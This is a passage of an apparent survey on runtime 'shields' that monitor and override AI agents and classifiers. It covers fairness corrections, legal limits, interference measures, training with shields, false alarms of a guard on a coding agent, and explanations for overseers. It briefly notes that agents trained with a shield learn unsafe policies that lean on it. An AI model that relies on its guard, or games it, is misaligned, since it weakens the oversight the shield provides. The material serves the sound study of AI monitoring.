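Critics object that fairness corrections disadvantage individuals for the sake of a statistic. The man who scored 0.88 came sixth in the corrected list, but a woman with the same score would have come third. A shield that decides on applicants one by one can also treat two people from the same group differently. In the earlier hiring example, the company had to reject every speaker of language A once 11 of them had offers for a team of 20. Someone it rejected for that reason might have got the job by applying a week earlier.

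The objection about timing can be answered fairly well. Timing matters in any hiring process because places run out, and any cut-off separates people who are almost identical. Also, when the penalty for overturning a decision rises with the classifier's confidence, the shield tends to overturn borderline decisions.

The complaint about group membership depends on whether scores mean the same thing in both groups. If a model underrates women because it learned from biased hiring decisions, a woman who scores 0.82 may be as capable as a man who scores 0.88, and the correction brings their treatment closer to their merits. If the scores are equally accurate for both groups, the correction favours the less qualified candidate. The company can't tell which is true from acceptance rates alone and needs evidence about how people later perform.

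US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating someone differently because of a protected attribute, from *disparate impact*, using a neutral-looking rule that disadvantages a group without sufficient justification. A fairness correction can reduce disparate impact through disparate treatment.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment in employment. Since 1991 it has also forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If a court regards a hiring classifier as such a test, a shield that overturns its results by race or sex would probably be illegal. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that New Haven could not discard the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern without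 strong evidence that using them would make it liable for disparate impact. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other attributes.

Federal pressure to correct disparate impact has weakened since 2025. Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, made such cases a low priority for federal agencies and set the goal of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. Federal regulators also proposed removing it from their lending rules in November 2025 and their housing rules in January 2026. An executive order can't repeal a statute, and Title VII still expressly allows disparate-impact claims, including private lawsuits. But a US employer now has less reason to fear federal action over unequal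 results, while the ban on altering individual results remains. The employer therefore probably takes less legal risk by using a monitor's findings to improve the model for future applicants than by using a shield to overturn decisions by group.

### A fair count from a biased model

A correction can make decisions look fair even though the model still predicts poorly for one group. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for loans, and half of each group would repay. The bank accepts 50 from each, so the gap in acceptance rates is zero. Of the 50 it accepts from group A, 45 would repay. For group B, the classifier does no better than chance, so only 25 of the 50 would. The bank has therefore rejected 25 people from B who would have repaid, but only five from A.

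A shield that enforces equal acceptance rates can't detect that a bank accepts 90 percent of the applicants who would repay in one group but only 50 percent in the other. A check for equal opportunity would detect this gap, but the bank lacks the repayment data it requires.

LinkedIn's target has a similar limitation, because Geyik and colleagues take the gender mix of the qualified candidates as given, and the search criteria determine who counts as qualified. If a recruiter requires ten years of uninterrupted work, and fewer women than men meet that condition, the program reproduces the gap.

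Supporters of runtime correction can reply that it does not have to hide anything. An operator can record both the model's recommendation and the final decision in each case, and monitor both. If the share of overturned recommendations grows, the model may be getting worse. Geyik and colleagues describe their reordering as a "fail-safe" that complements efforts to remove bias from the data and the model. They placed it last because LinkedIn applies other filters after the model has scored the candidates, so even an unbiased model could lead to a biased list.

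The reply works only if somebody examines the uncorrected recommendations. Guidehouse received data on the impressions each ad achieved under VRS, but not on costs or on what delivery would have been without the correction. It could confirm that Meta met its targets, but it could not tell whether the underlying software was becoming more or less biased.

### Corrections that change later decisions

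A correction to a bank's lending decisions can change both who applies next and the next model, because accepted applicants tell their friends, rejected ones stop applying, and the bank retrains its classifier on the loans it has granted. If a shield approves extra loans and many of the borrowers can't repay them, the retrained classifier may become even less favourable to their group.

Imana and colleagues cite earlier work showing that fairness constraints can discourage advertisers from taking part. If housing ads become more expensive and landlords buy fewer of them, everyone sees fewer offers. Imana and colleagues also cite simulations in which corrections led to levelling down unless the platform shared the cost. They suggest that Meta could pay part of the cost or require VRS to deliver at least as many impressions as the uncorrected system.

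The formal guarantees hold under some of these effects. The finite-horizon shields of Cano and colleagues still limit the final gap when the mix of applicants shifts, but energy shields can no longer guarantee one exact target once the bank retrains its classifier. Neither guarantee covers what happens to people after the decision, such as whether they repay.

Fairness interventions can also help by producing feedback. A classifier that wrongly rejects members of group B may never receive evidence of its mistake, because the bank sees repayments only from people it accepts. The energy shield in the previous section accepted 13 percent of the members of B whom the classifier would have rejected, or about seven of every 100 applicants from that group. Because it chose them at random, their repayments would give the bank a random sample of the people its classifier turns down. However, these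 extra loans may be an expensive way to collect data, and they may leave some borrowers worse off.

If the bank instead retrains the classifier using the shield's final decisions as the correct answers, the classifier may learn to imitate the corrections. The shield would then intervene less often, even though the classifier would be no better at predicting repayment. To avoid this, the bank has to mark overturned decisions in its data and train on whether borrowers repaid.

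### The need to know each person's group

A fairness shield needs data on each applicant's group, but many organisations don't record it, and some aren't allowed to ask for it. Removing group membership from the classifier's inputs doesn't remove bias, because other features, such as a postcode, can reveal the same information. Without group records, organisations also can't measure the gap in outcomes between groups.

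Meta's user database contains no information about race. VRS uses gender as users report it and estimates race from surname and area of residence, a method called *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding*. Suppose that, among people with a certain surname, 40 percent are Black and 60 percent are white. The user's area is home to 0.02 percent of the country's Black population and 0.005 percent of its white population. The estimated probability that the user is Black is

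(0.4 × 0.02) / (0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.005) = 0.73.

Meta counts a user towards a group if the estimate reaches 50 percent. Under the settlement, it may use these estimates only for totals, and it adds random noise to the totals so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race. In tests with synthetic data, Guidehouse found that the measured variance depends on the cut-off, though it considered 50 percent reasonable.

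Wrong group labels weaken the guarantee. Suppose two groups are equally large, one label in ten is wrong in each, and the errors are unrelated to the decisions. A true gap of 0.125 then appears in the record as 0.1, so a shield with a limit of 0.1 would not intervene.

The best reply is that the group data can be kept from the classifier, while the shield or monitor stores only counts. This reduces the risk of misuse, but somebody still has to collect the data lawfully. The US regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. An exception requires lenders to collect some of this information for home loans, so that regulators can monitor the lenders. For most other consumer loans, a US bank couldn't simply ask applicants for the group data a shield needs.

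The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 prohibits processing especially sensitive data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on that list, so a shield that compares men and women is subject only to the ordinary data-protection rules.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, from 2024, adds an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most systems for hiring and credit scoring, and providers are the companies that develop such systems or sell them under their own name. They may use sensitive data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data, may not pass it on and must delete it once they have corrected the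 bias.

These conditions suit a developer who examines training data before release better than a bank whose shield needs every new applicant's ethnic group for as long as it runs. The exception also covers only providers, so it excludes a bank that uses another company's system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to organisations that use AI systems and to systems that aren't high-risk.

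## What intervention costs

Meta's correction made it 12 percent more expensive to reach 1,000 people with an ad, while LinkedIn's had no measurable effect on how recruiters behaved. Counting the corrected decisions would not have predicted either result. Engineers still commonly ask for a shield that intervenes "as little as possible", which can mean at least five different things.

### Five ways to measure interference

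- The *number* of interventions counts every changed decision once.
- The *weighted cost* counts some changes more than others. Overturning two borderline recommendations at a cost of 0.2 each is cheaper than overturning one clear recommendation at 0.9.
- The *duration* is the number of steps in a row for which the shield overrides the agent.
- The *distance* is how far the executed action lies from the proposed one. Speeds can be compared this way, but "accept" and "reject" can't.
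- *Permissiveness* concerns all the agents a shield might supervise, and asks how many of those that comply with the rule it leaves alone. Once a rule tolerates some risk, this can conflict with safety, as Heck and colleagues proved.

A shield for several agents also has to divide the disruption among them. Könighofer and colleagues describe a criterion under which the shield changes the actions of as few agents as possible. At a crossing with three delivery robots, such a shield would stop one robot completely rather than slow down all three.

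Two of these measures can rank two shields in opposite order. For example, suppose the earlier robot is 10 metres from an obstacle, with a safety margin of 8 metres. Its controller sets the speed once a second and always proposes 3 metres per second. One shield, a filter, lets the margin shrink by at most half each second. If the proposed speed would shrink it more, the filter substitutes the nearest permitted speed. The other shield stops the robot if the proposed speed would take the margin below zero, and otherwise leaves the speed unchanged.

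| Second | Filter: speed (change) | Stopping shield: speed (change) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (0) | 3 (0) |
| 2 | 2.5 (0.5) | 3 (0) |
| 3 | 1.25 (1.75) | 0 (3) |
| 4 | 0.63 (2.37) | 0 (3) |
| Total | 3 interventions (4.6) | 2 interventions (6) |

The stopping shield intervenes less often, but the filter changes the speed less in total. This remains true however long the controller keeps proposing 3 metres per second. A passenger would probably prefer the filter, while an operator who has to review every intervention would prefer the stopping shield.

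### Handing control back within k steps

Suppose the farm road has a green light and the traffic-light controller proposes switching green directly to the highway, although both roads must have red in between. The shield can turn both lights red or keep the farm road green. If it turns both red, the highway may have green in the next step, so the controller's next proposal can pass unchanged. If it keeps the farm road green, the same proposal breaks the rule again, and the shield has to overrule the controller again.

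Bloem and colleagues made the length of such corrections part of the specification. A *k-stabilising* shield may change the controller's output only when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable in the worst case, and then for at most k consecutive steps. Formally, the corrected output must satisfy the rule in every run, and

deviation(shield, controller) ≤ violation(controller).

The left side is 0 as long as the shield deviates only within these recovery periods, and infinite otherwise. The right side is 0 until the controller makes a second error during a recovery period, and then becomes infinite. The shield therefore can't deviate outside a recovery period unless such a second error has occurred. After that error, the shield enters a *fail-safe mode*, in which it still enforces the rule but no longer limits its interference. Bloem and colleagues justify this by assuming that errors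 are rare, and they also describe a variant that starts a new recovery period instead.

After an error, the shield also has to evaluate the controller's later outputs without knowing which correct output the error replaced. In the traffic-light example, the correct output could have been to turn both lights red or to leave the farm road green. The shield counts the next output as a second error only if it is wrong in both cases.

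A program finds the smallest k by solving a safety game for k = 1, then k = 2 and so on. For the traffic lights, it found a shield with k = 1 in a fraction of a second. When the researchers planted two bugs in a controller, the shield changed only the two wrong outputs in a run of 15 steps. They also tested nine sets of rules for a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which component may use a shared data connection. Three sets needed k = 1 and took 0.1 seconds each. Another three needed k = 2 and took between 8 seconds and 4 minutes. The program found no answer for the remaining three within an hour.

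The effects of a short correction can outlast the correction itself. In one test, a shield blocked an arbiter from starting a data transfer one step too early. The shield changed the arbiter's output for only that step, but the arbiter continued as if the transfer had begun and granted no other access for three more steps.

For some rules, no finite k limits how long the shield must intervene after a single error. Suppose a machine must choose one of two modes at the start and keep it forever, and the controller's first output is invalid. The shield has to choose a mode. If the controller then uses the other mode, the shield must overrule it at every later step.

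### Weighing interference against performance

A limit on the length of corrections presupposes that errors are clear-cut. A growing queue at a junction has no single moment at which the controller has gone wrong. In 2019 researchers proposed *quantitative shields* for such cases. They assign one cost to interference and another to the system's behaviour, and look for the shield that achieves

min over shields of max over controllers of E[λ · I + (1 − λ) · B].

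E is the expected value. In the simplest version, I is the long-run share of decisions that the shield changes, and B is the average cost of the behaviour, such as the difference between the numbers of cars waiting in the two directions. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, expresses how much the engineers trust the controller. With λ = 0.4, a change is worthwhile only if it reduces later behaviour costs by more than 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 in total. With λ = 0.8, the reduction must be more than 4. Taking the maximum covers the worst possible controller, so the program doesn't need to analyse the real one.

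The researchers trained a neural network to control the lights at two junctions in a traffic simulator. They then added shields with different values of λ and measured the total waiting time:

- With a small λ, the shields intervened often and made traffic worse, because they were much simpler than the controller.
- With λ = 0.4, the shield reduced waiting times, even in the kind of traffic for which the controller had been trained.
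- With λ = 0.5 or more, the shields never intervened.

For most values of λ, the shields changed well under 10 percent of the decisions. The gains were larger in rush-hour traffic, which the controller had not been trained on. In another test, a poorly trained controller worked well for half of the simulation and then kept the main road's light red. A shield got traffic moving again by changing only 20 decisions.

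The best shield therefore intervened more than the least intrusive one. Minimal interference makes sense when the agent has better information than the shield about everything except the safety rule, but here the shield sometimes made better traffic decisions than the agent. The formula's guarantee applies only to the simplified model of the junction, in which cars arrive with fixed probabilities. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) presents a version that updates this model during use.

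### Masking, replacing or projecting actions

Engineers can enforce the same safety rule on a learning agent in three ways. *Masking* limits the agent to safe actions, as a pre-shield does. *Replacement* swaps an unsafe proposal for some safe action, such as a random one or a predefined fallback. *Projection* swaps the unsafe proposal for the safe action closest to it.

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared all three using the same set of safe states. In their main test, a simulated drone with four rotors had to hover at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each configuration. The table gives the reward after training, where values closer to zero are better, and the share of steps in which the shield changed the action. Replacement actions were random:

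| Learning algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39; 23% | −0.31; 47% | −0.43 |
| PPO, discrete actions | −0.13; 2% | −0.34; 46% | −0.25 |
| TD3 | −0.19; 12% | −0.25; 26% | −0.16 |
| DQN | −0.05; 0% | −0.09; 12% | −0.15 |

Masking has no comparable intervention rate. With SAC, the fifth algorithm, replacement changed 5 percent of actions and projection changed 52 percent. Replacement again earned more reward (−0.15 compared with −0.20).

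All three methods prevented every violation. Without them, agents trained with three of the five algorithms had violation rates of 94 to 96 percent and earned far less reward, so safety and performance went together in this task. In a simpler pendulum-balancing test, the three methods hardly differed.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend replacement, which did best on average and was easy to build. They advise against projection unless engineers already have a suitable safety filter. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem at every step, and rounding errors sometimes left that problem without a solution. The best method varied with the learning algorithm, though. Projection got the highest reward with continuous PPO, although it intervened twice as often as replacement, and masking did best with TD3.

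Projection makes the smallest possible change to each proposal, yet it usually led to more interventions. One likely reason is *action aliasing*, a term used by Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. Suppose a robot may drive at no more than 4 metres per second. Whether the agent proposes 5, 6 or 9, the robot drives at 4 and the agent receives the same reward, so it cannot learn from that reward that 5 was closer to being acceptable than 9. A random replacement, by contrast, often leads to a worse result than a safe action the agent chose itself, which gives the agent a reason to avoid interventions.

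A penalty that grows with the distance between the proposed and the executed action removes this ambiguity. In a pendulum task, Markgraf and colleagues found that a small penalty cut interventions from 170 to about one and also raised the reward. Larger penalties did worse. With the same learning algorithm, penalties slightly reduced performance in a task where a robot had to find the shortest path around obstacles. The best route runs close to the forbidden area, so an agent that keeps its distance loses time.

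The researchers also tested agents whose learning algorithm accounts for the projection directly. With suitable adjustments, these agents usually matched or outperformed agents that treated the shield as just part of their environment, but they took 3 to 12 times as long to train.

How strict a mask should be depends on what it excludes. In one task from *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), the law limited how often a controller could choose the action "off", and the researchers' mask allowed it only when predicted consumption was above a threshold. Without a mask, the agent never learned an effective policy. The mask helped by excluding choices that experts already considered wasteful. A mask based on an imprecise safety model can instead hinder learning. Könighofer and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive shield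 can keep an agent from exploring its environment properly and finding its best policy.

### Agents that rely on their shield

An agent that trains with a shield adapts to it. Markgraf and colleagues describe the result as "an unsafe policy that acts in a safeguarded environment". The SAC agent that trained with projection still needed a correction in about half of its steps after training. This did no harm while the shield was on, but without it the drone would have carried out the unsafe actions. The Snake players and the agents tested by Carr and colleagues did much worse when they suddenly lost their shields, although phasing the shield out avoided most of the violations.

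Penalizing interventions often reduces reliance on them. With discrete PPO and projection, a fixed penalty for each intervention lowered the drone's intervention rate from 46 to 2 percent and improved its reward from −0.34 to −0.24. With TD3 and replacement, however, the rate stayed about the same and the reward fell slightly.

Removing the shield can be unsafe even when a table reports an intervention rate of zero. A true rate of 0.4 percent rounds to zero, but if unsafe proposals occur independently at that rate, a run of 100 steps has a 33 percent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). Without the shield, the agent can also reach states it never visited in training, where its proposals may be worse.

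Adding a shield only after training creates the reverse problem. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) points out that interventions interfere with the agent's learned policy and can make it suboptimal. For example, the shield may repeatedly turn back a delivery robot that learned to take a narrow shortcut, whereas a robot trained with the shield would have learned another route. Operators who intend to keep a shield therefore have good reason to train the agent with it. They can still record how often the agent proposes unsafe actions, which indicates how much would go wrong if the shield failed.

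### A thousand false alarms for ten catches

Even a shield that rarely makes mistakes can intervene mostly by mistake. Suppose software agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are harmful. The guard catches 99 percent of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of harmless ones:

- Correct blocks: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9.
- Needless blocks: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000.

Only about one block in a hundred prevents any harm. Better detection barely changes this, since catching every harmful action would add only 0.1 correct blocks a day. For half of all blocks to be justified, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.001 percent. In Anthropic's test, the guard for its coding agent wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of actions, a rate that would produce 4,000 needless blocks per million harmless actions.

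The guard is worthwhile if the loss from a harmful action, H, is at least about 101 times the loss from a needless block, c, so that 9.9 · H > 1,000 · c. A deleted customer database easily meets that condition if a block only makes the agent look for another method. Each block is a greater loss if a person has to review it. At one minute each, the reviews would take almost 17 hours a day, and 99 of every 100 would turn up nothing. Reviewers are then likely to start approving actions out of habit, as most of Anthropic's paid testers did.

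Shields computed from a model produce a different kind of false alarm. Krasowski and colleagues explain that a sound safety check may reject a safe action but never accepts an unsafe one. If the model is correct, the shield therefore catches every unsafe action, and its needless interventions come from cautious assumptions, such as overestimating how fast a pedestrian can run. A more precise model can remove some of these interventions without missing any danger, whereas raising a learned guard's alarm threshold usually means missing more harmful actions.

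### When the shield overrules a person

When a system overrules people rather than software agents, the people may resent it and stop cooperating or switch it off. In 2017 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research organisation funded by insurers, reported on cars that owners had brought to dealers for service. Only about half of the systems that warn drivers or steer when a car leaves its lane were switched on, compared with more than 90 percent of the systems that warn or brake before a frontal collision. Lane systems may be switched off more often because they react to many harmless movements, but the survey couldn't establish the cause.

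A laboratory experiment gives more direct evidence about false alarms. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students perform a tracking task while watching for system failures with the help of an automatic alarm. An alarm that often went off without cause reduced overall performance more than one that missed failures. The false alarms affected both how the students responded to the alarm and how far they relied on it when it was silent. This alarm only gave warnings, so the results may not fully apply to a system that takes control.

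The most serious known failures of automatic correction involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Its flight-control software included MCAS, a function that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. MCAS activated on one flight in 2018 and another in 2019, each time because a single sensor gave faulty readings. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. On the first flight, the pilots counteracted MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. The day before, a different crew had the same problem in the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting power to the motor that MCAS used.

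Boeing's redesign compares two sensors, which makes a false activation less likely. It also reduces the damage from a false activation by limiting the number and size of interventions. The function now activates only once per event and can't push the nose down further than the pilots can correct with the control column.

When people can switch a system off, gentler enforcement can prevent more accidents than stricter enforcement. Suppose a strict system prevents 90 percent of a type of accident but only half of drivers keep it on, while a milder one prevents 60 percent and 95 percent of drivers keep it on. If drivers who switch the systems off are as accident-prone as those who keep them on, the strict system prevents 45 percent of these accidents overall and the milder one 57 percent. The designers of the fighter jets' ground collision system followed similar reasoning when they ranked "do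 not impede" above "avoid collisions".

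## Explaining interventions to operators and to the people affected

When a shield stops a car from accelerating, the driver may want to know why, and so may the engineer who decides whether the shield is too strict. A precise reason always exists, because the shield is derived from an exact rule and a model. But the program that computes a shield usually keeps only a table of the permitted actions in every state, and Cano Córdoba concedes that to its user a shield is "a sort of black box". The table for one shield on a simulated three-lane highway has 232,216 entries.

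Someone who asks for a reason may have any of three questions in mind:

- Why is this situation risky?
- Why did the shield refuse this action?
- What would have happened if the agent had taken it?

The table answers none of them.

### Three trees instead of one table

*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* answers each question with a separate tree. The program compares the risk of every action with the permitted limit and sorts the states into four categories:

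- In a *safe* state, every action stays within the limit.
- In a *critical* state, some actions stay within the limit and others exceed it.
- In a *dangerous* state, every action exceeds the limit, but no harm has occurred yet.
- In an *unsafe* state, the agent has already broken the rule.

The simplified car from the section on classical shields can illustrate this. Its speed v is 0, 1 or 2, its gap to the obstacle is d, and its limit is zero risk. Before a crash, its states fall into these categories:

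| Speed | Dangerous | Critical | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | d = 1 | d ≥ 2 |
| 1 | – | d = 1 to 3 | d ≥ 4 |
| 2 | d = 1 | d = 2 or 3 | d ≥ 4 |

A *decision tree* reaches a category through a series of yes-or-no questions. Three are enough here:

1. Is the gap at least 4? If so, the state is safe.
2. If not, is the car parked with a gap of at least 2? If so, the state is safe.
3. If not, is the car at speed 2 with a gap of 1? If so, the state is dangerous. Otherwise it is critical.

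At d = 3 and v = 1, the first tree classifies the state as "critical". A second tree covers only the states in the same leaf of the first tree and gives the permitted actions. The car may brake or hold its speed, but at speed 1 it needs a gap of at least 4 to accelerate. The third tree shows that accelerating, the refused action, would lead to a gap of 1 at speed 2, where even braking ends in a crash.

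The program builds the first tree in advance and the other two on request. The first tree classifies every state of the model correctly, so it is an exact description.

### A refused step on a frozen lake

The third tree is more complicated when outcomes depend on chance. In one test, an agent crosses an icy grid with holes. Each move has a 0.05 probability of slipping in a different direction, and the shield blocks any action whose risk of ending in a hole exceeds 0.075. At position (6, 7), it blocks the agent from moving north.

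To justify the refusal, the program assumes that the agent moves north once and then always takes the safest action. It finds the most likely path into a hole, then the next most likely, and adds up their probabilities until the total exceeds the limit. Here the displayed paths total 0.08. If the three most likely paths had probabilities of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, for example, the program would stop after the third.

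Stopping early keeps the tree small, but the total is then only a lower bound on the risk. Two refused actions could both show 0.08 when one has a true risk of 0.09 and the other 0.3. An operator who wants to compare refused actions therefore needs their full risks as well. The tree also doesn't show why the limit should be 0.075, so someone who considers 0.08 acceptable has to raise that with whoever chose the limit.

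### How small the trees are

The researchers also tested their method on highway driving and on an aircraft that has to follow a centreline while taxiing. Tree sizes are numbers of nodes, which include both the questions and the final answers. The second tree's size is an average:

| Task | Table entries | Single tree for the whole shield | First tree | Second tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
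| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Splitting the explanation helps mainly when a single tree would be large. For the largest shield, an operator deals with about 102 nodes instead of 555, and follows only one path through each tree. With two lanes and a fixed speed, splitting doesn't help. Tree sizes also depend on the features that engineers supply, such as the distance to the nearest hole.

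The researchers measured explainability by tree size and left a user study to future work. A tree with 57 nodes is easier to read than a table with 232,216 entries, but nobody has tested whether operators understand it or make better decisions with it. The tree is probably more useful to an engineer investigating an incident than to a driver who has only a second to react.

Cano Córdoba suggests building explanations into shields, using decision trees or a layer that produces ordinary language, and expects that such shields may intervene somewhat more than necessary. In the simplified car example, the rule "accelerate only if the gap is at least 4" is easy to remember and safe at every speed, but it keeps a parked car from pulling away at a gap of 2 or 3, which the maximally permissive shield allows.

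An exact explanation can still be wrong about the world, because it describes the model. If a sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there, the trees will produce a logically correct explanation based on the wrong gap. That explanation is still useful, since an operator who reads "gap: 3" and sees an empty road knows to check the sensor.

### A test with 270 people

Shefin, Le and colleagues (2024), in *xSRL*, tested three kinds of explanation on people. Simulated agents had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker interfered with their actions, and only some agents had protection against risky actions. Each participant received one kind of explanation: estimates of reward and risk for single actions, a graph summarising the agent's overall behaviour, or a graph that included the estimates. Participants then had to work out what the agent would do in a risky state, why,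 and whether it would succeed.

| Explanation | Correct answers, unprotected agents | Correct answers, protected agents |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates only | 48.1% | 68.9% |
| Graph only | 60.4% | 73.7% |
| Graph with estimates | 60.4% | 77.4% |

The advantage of the combined explanation over the graph alone was 10 of 270 answers, which could easily be chance. The study had no group without an explanation, so it can't establish how much any of the explanations helped.

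With the combined explanation, participants answered 79 and 81 percent of questions correctly about two agents protected by a separate safety program, and 72 percent about an agent that had learned its task and safety together. This is modest evidence that people find a separate enforcer, such as a shield, easier to understand. However, the graphs predicted the agent's next action correctly in only 32 to 63 percent of cases, whereas the trees for shields match the shield exactly.

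Shefin and colleagues measured understanding, which is separate from whether an explanation makes people more willing to accept an override or better at recognising a mistaken one.

### When the reason lies in other people's results

When a safety shield refuses an action, the explanation is the obstacle ahead. When a fairness shield rejects an applicant, the explanation lies in other people's results, such as the 11 offers that speakers of language A already have in the hiring example, rather than in a comparable fact about the applicant. If the shield minimises expected cost, the explanation can also include people who haven't applied yet. An energy shield selects at random which people to reject.

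Rejected applicants often find it useful to learn what would have changed the decision, such as asking for a smaller loan. When an intervention caused the rejection, the explanation is that the decision would have changed if they had belonged to the other group, applied a week earlier or had better luck, none of which they can act on.

An explanation should enable people to understand, review and challenge an automated decision, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. A bank that tells an applicant, "We changed your result to meet a group limit," doesn't meet this standard. The statement is true, but it gives the applicant nothing to check.

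A fuller letter could come closer. For the last applicant of a quarter, it might read: "Our system recommended you for a loan. We had accepted 120 of 200 applicants from your group and 100 of 200 from the other group. Accepting you would have raised the gap in acceptance rates to 10.2 percentage points, and our limit is 10." An auditor could confirm every number without learning who the other applicants were. The applicant could dispute the group label, the count or the limit.

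The letter also creates a legal risk. In the United States, a similar letter to a job applicant could document that the employer altered results by race or sex, which Title VII forbids. Employers therefore have a reason to be vague about the details applicants most need.

### Would the applicant accept the reason?

A complete explanation may still leave the applicant dissatisfied. In an experiment in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), people who learned that they had received a failing result from an algorithm rated the process about one point less fair on a seven-point scale. Part of any complaint about a correction will therefore be about the result, not the explanation.

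People also disagree about whether algorithms should favour marginalised groups. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, asked 1,193 people about algorithms for hiring and bail. "Fair" algorithms ignored group membership, "discriminatory" ones favoured historically privileged groups, and "affirmative" ones favoured historically marginalised groups when candidates were otherwise similar. Participants of all political leanings approved of fair algorithms and condemned discriminatory ones. For hiring, liberals rated affirmative algorithms as highly as fair ones, while conservatives rated them as poorly as discriminatory ones. For bail, racial minorities and the majority disagreed about affirmative algorithms.

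Lima and colleagues also told some participants that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust to certain groups. This had no effect on their opinion of the algorithms, so a paragraph about past injustice would probably not win over a sceptical applicant. However, the participants were judging a description and hadn't been rejected themselves. The algorithms they read about always favoured the same group, whereas a shield with a symmetric limit helps whichever group has fallen behind. People may find such a shield more acceptable, but the experiments didn't test this.

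The cause of a gap also affects whether people consider it fair. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026), participants judged a model that performed better for one group. They did not automatically consider the gap fair when the model had more training data for that group. If it had less, they were more likely to attribute the gap to the difficulty of the task and accept it. A bank that explains only the size of its gap therefore omits information that people use to judge it.

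*Fair Machine Guidance to Enhance Fair Decision Making in Biased People* (2024) describes how 49 people reacted when an AI system guided them towards fairer decisions between groups. Eight were convinced and recognised their own bias. Nine became less sure what fairness was. One objected that anyone who can afford to repay should get a favourable decision, and that race should not alter the percentages. The one-line letter would prompt the same objection, and it doesn't contain an answer.

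### Reasons that concern the individual

Reasons based on individual fairness (similar results for similar people) are more personal. In *Taming the AI Monster*, Baum, Biewer and colleagues describe a monitor for a university employee who checks a program's scores for doctoral applicants. The program uses the rank of the applicant's last university, their grades and a test result.

Whenever the program scores someone, the monitor invents similar applicants and has the program score them as well. It searches for a pair i and i′ that violates

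difference between scores(i, i′) ≤ f(difference between applicants(i, i′)),

where f sets how far two scores may differ for a given difference between the applicants. Suppose someone scores 48 and needs 50. The monitor finds that an invented applicant with slightly worse grades would have scored 63, although f allows a difference of only 5 for such a small change. The employee now has a concrete reason to decide the case herself. The Clemont tool from the section on measuring fairness compares only real applicants, so it could find this problem only if a suitable person happened to apply.

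Baum and colleagues don't let the monitor correct the score automatically, because there may be a good reason for treating two similar people differently. Their monitor detects only unfairness that the program introduces, not unfairness in the data or in the employee's decision.

The two kinds of fairness can conflict. Suppose the monitor examined a bank's decisions after a fairness shield had corrected them, and its measure of similarity ignored group membership. It could then flag a correction as unfair because an otherwise identical applicant from the other group would have received the loan. Someone would have to decide which rule takes precedence, since explaining the correction can't resolve the conflict.

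### What overseers need and what they do

Organisations often rely on a person to catch the mistakes that automatic checks miss. The EDPS adopts four conditions for this to work. Overseers must have the means to intervene, the information to judge a decision, the freedom to overrule it and the intention to do the job properly. A good explanation gives overseers the information they need but doesn't meet the other three conditions.

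From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much support they received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes.

Experts who are free to overrule a machine still defer to it. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, radiologists at all levels of experience were significantly less accurate. An audit of VioGén, which estimates the risk of domestic violence in Spain, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. That figure is weaker evidence of deference, because if VioGén were right 95 percent of the time, a perfect overseer would agree with it just as often. Stronger evidence would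 be how often officers agree with VioGén when it is wrong.

Explanations can increase overreliance on a system's recommendations. In an experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described to them, and wrong recommendations with simple, easily understood explanations made their choices significantly less accurate. The EDPS also cites research in which explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard, the explanation was simple and people were rewarded for good decisions. The effect of an explanation therefore depends on the task, and designers have to test it.

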